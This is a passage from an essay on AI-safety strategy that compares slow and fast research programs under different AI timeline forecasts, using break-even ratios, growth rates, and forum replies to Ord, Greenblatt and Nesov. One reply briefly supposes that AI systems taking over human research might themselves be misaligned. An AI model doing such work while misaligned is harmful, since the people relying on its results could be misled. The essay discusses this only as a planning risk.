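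### Acting for long or short timelines

Ord argues that slow work can have a payoff large enough to outweigh the discount for arriving late. In his Forethought essay, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best option about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. People's best options are often several times better than their second best. His guess holds up fairly well in the running example, even though that example is much less favourable to slow work than his forecast. Compared with a two-year program, the break-even ratio under the lognormal is 1.6 for a five-year program and 2.8 for a ten-year one. For a twenty-year program the ratio is 6, so being several times better may not be enough.

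Ord explains large payoffs mainly by compound growth. He helped found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to charity and grew to more than 10,000 members in 17 years. Each break-even ratio implies a required growth rate. A payoff six times as large after an extra 18 years requires growth of about 10% a year, because 1.104^18 is about 6. The required rate is 19% under the exponential forecast and about 40% under a forecast with a late peak at year 15.

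Forethought's January 2026 note on leverage estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much work on AI risk, has historically grown 10–25% a year. If a slow program's value grew that fast, it would roughly break even or do better under the lognormal. But the value of a research result need not grow at the same rate as a community. Growing organisations also produce benefits along the way, unlike a theory that is useless until finished.

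Ord accepts another argument against slow work, which is that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, so direct work is worth more today. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

Greenblatt replied to Ord on LessWrong that most people should still focus on short timelines. He agreed that forecasts should be broad, but gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also argued that work aimed at short timelines has more *leverage*, meaning more effect if that scenario happens, because fewer people will have worked on the problem, the world will have changed less, and the risks will be higher.

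Suppose preventing a disaster is twice as tractable when AI arrives within twenty years as when it arrives later. Under the lognormal forecast, the fast program's relative value becomes 2 × (69.5% − 11.8%) + 11.8%, or 127%, compared with 11.8% for the slow one. The break-even ratio rises from 6 to about 11. This difference in tractability can matter as much as the choice between ordinary one-peaked curves.

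Greenblatt also argues that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less true. This doesn't raise the fast program's estimated value, because the break-even formula already counts its full payoff however late AI arrives. If today's methods would be useless on the systems of the late 2040s, the fast program would lose the value it gets from scenarios where AI arrives then, and the ratio would drop from 6 to about 5. Greenblatt's argument is a reason not to make that deduction.

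He was most sympathetic to the counterargument that people should work on improving the future as well as on preventing catastrophe, and that work on improving it has more leverage if AI comes late. Forethought's note partly supports this. It concludes that work to prevent an AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research is automated in two to ten years, and that work on improving a future without a takeover probably has the most if automation takes longer. Within the two-to-ten-year range, researchers who can start immediately should aim at the early end and funders at the later end, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry.

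Mia and Will, who helped write the note, also estimated how valuable the future would be without a takeover. They each multiplied their probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, empowering people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation. By Mia's estimates, a future in which AI research is automated in 2035 is 29% more valuable than one where this happens in 2027, and 93% more valuable than one where it happens in 2045. Will's figures were 54% and 58%. The 93% seems to reflect an arithmetic error, because Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14. Using 0.157 would make the figure about 75%.

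These numbers slightly favour fast programs. The break-even ratio for work on preventing a takeover rises from 6 to between 7.5 and 9 if AI arriving in years 2 to 5 gets the 2027 value, AI arriving in years 5 to 20 gets the 2035 value and anything later gets the 2045 value. The inputs are guesses, and Forethought says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have changed the order.

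A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected to Ord's essay, saying that people worried about AI were doing too little to delay it and relatively too much to solve alignment. Delay and slow research each make the other more valuable. Under the lognormal, a ten-year delay would raise a twenty-year program's chance of finishing first from 12% to 25%, so each percentage point increase in the chance of such a delay raises the program's expected value by about 1%. A funder of slow research therefore has some reason to support policy work too.

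Vladimir Nesov's argument, that AI researchers could finish a slow program that people had begun, doesn't depend on AI arriving late. With λ again as the share of the payoff that survives if AI comes first, the break-even ratio becomes

S(d) / [S(D) + λ(1 − S(D))].

| Forecast | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, median only | 23 | 17 | 5.5 |
| Lognormal | 6 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
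| Two peaks, late one at year 30 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Two peaks, late one at year 15 | About 450 | 61 | 7 |

If λ is 0.1, the range of ratios narrows to about 2 to 7, and the shape of the tail matters much less. For many slow programs, finding out whether AI could take over the work may be more useful than refining the estimate of S(20).

The replies to Nesov disagree about how large λ is. Nikola Jurkovic worried that nobody directing the AI researchers would choose the program. johnswentworth answered that outside researchers could do the work themselves with publicly available models, since no company stays far ahead for long. Lucas Teixeira objected that the companies control the computing power and might use it to speed up their own research. Thane Ruthenis added that they might stop offering their best models to the public. If progress accelerates, a model only 90 days behind the frontier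 could be much less capable.

λ could also be negative. Charbel-Raphaël suggested that handing AI researchers a mistaken theory might entrench bad ideas, and another reply pointed out that the AI systems doing the work might themselves be misaligned. These objections favour beginning with the parts of a slow program that would make a handover safer, such as a clear statement of the problem and a way for people to check proposed solutions. Engineering can wait, as Jurkovic suggests, until AI makes it cheap.

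Mowshowitz criticises plans that assume AI can't arrive in 2027 and also plans that have no fallback if it doesn't. A twenty-year program on its own is open to the first criticism, but it can be the fallback in a larger portfolio. However, under the lognormal, its chance of finishing before AI arrives falls from 11.8% to 9.4%, or by about a fifth, if it starts four years late.

### Reporting an estimate

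A useful estimate gives readers enough information to replace any assumption they disagree with. The table uses the running example to show what to include, and lists the errors that a missing entry often hides.

| What to report | Running example | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| The milestone and why it is the deadline | First general AI system, used as a stand-in for transformative AI | Combining forecasts of different events under the name "AGI" |
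| The forecast's date and conditions | Metaculus, 2026, unconditional, made before METR's report | Using a forecast that excludes slowdowns as if it included them |
| The pooling rule | Recency-weighted; details for date questions not published | Treating a pooled tail as a view that most forecasters share |
| The maturation time and its spread | Exactly 20 years | Putting an average finishing time into S(D) |
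| Whether S(D) was asked for or extrapolated | Extrapolated from the median and upper quartile | Working out year 20 from the median alone |
| The chance that AI never arrives | Assumed to be zero | Counting "never" as successful survival |
| A central figure and a range | About 12%; 8–25% if the yearly chance never rises after the median | Reporting 11.8% from one curve as if the decimal meant something |
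| What is left if AI comes first | λ = 0 | Assuming that unfinished work is worthless without saying so |
| The comparison with an alternative | Break-even ratio of about 6 against a two-year program | Rejecting a program because S(20) is low, without checking what else the money could do |
| The response to news | S(20) of 12%, 7% or 3% if the two-year chance doubles | Moving the median and leaving readers to guess what happened to the tail |

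*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is a good model for the entry on "never", because it gives the chance of AGI before 2100 separately from the date. The superforecasters put that chance at 80%, with a median date of 2047 if AGI does arrive by then. The median alone leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't.

The most serious errors are hard to spot in a finished estimate. Ord warns that uncertainty about timelines doesn't entitle people to believe whichever timeline they like. With the same quartiles, a supporter of a slow program can choose a late peak at year 30 and report 24%, while an opponent can choose one at year 15 and report almost nothing. Planners can guard against this by writing down the curves they will consider and their weights before calculating what any of them implies for the program.
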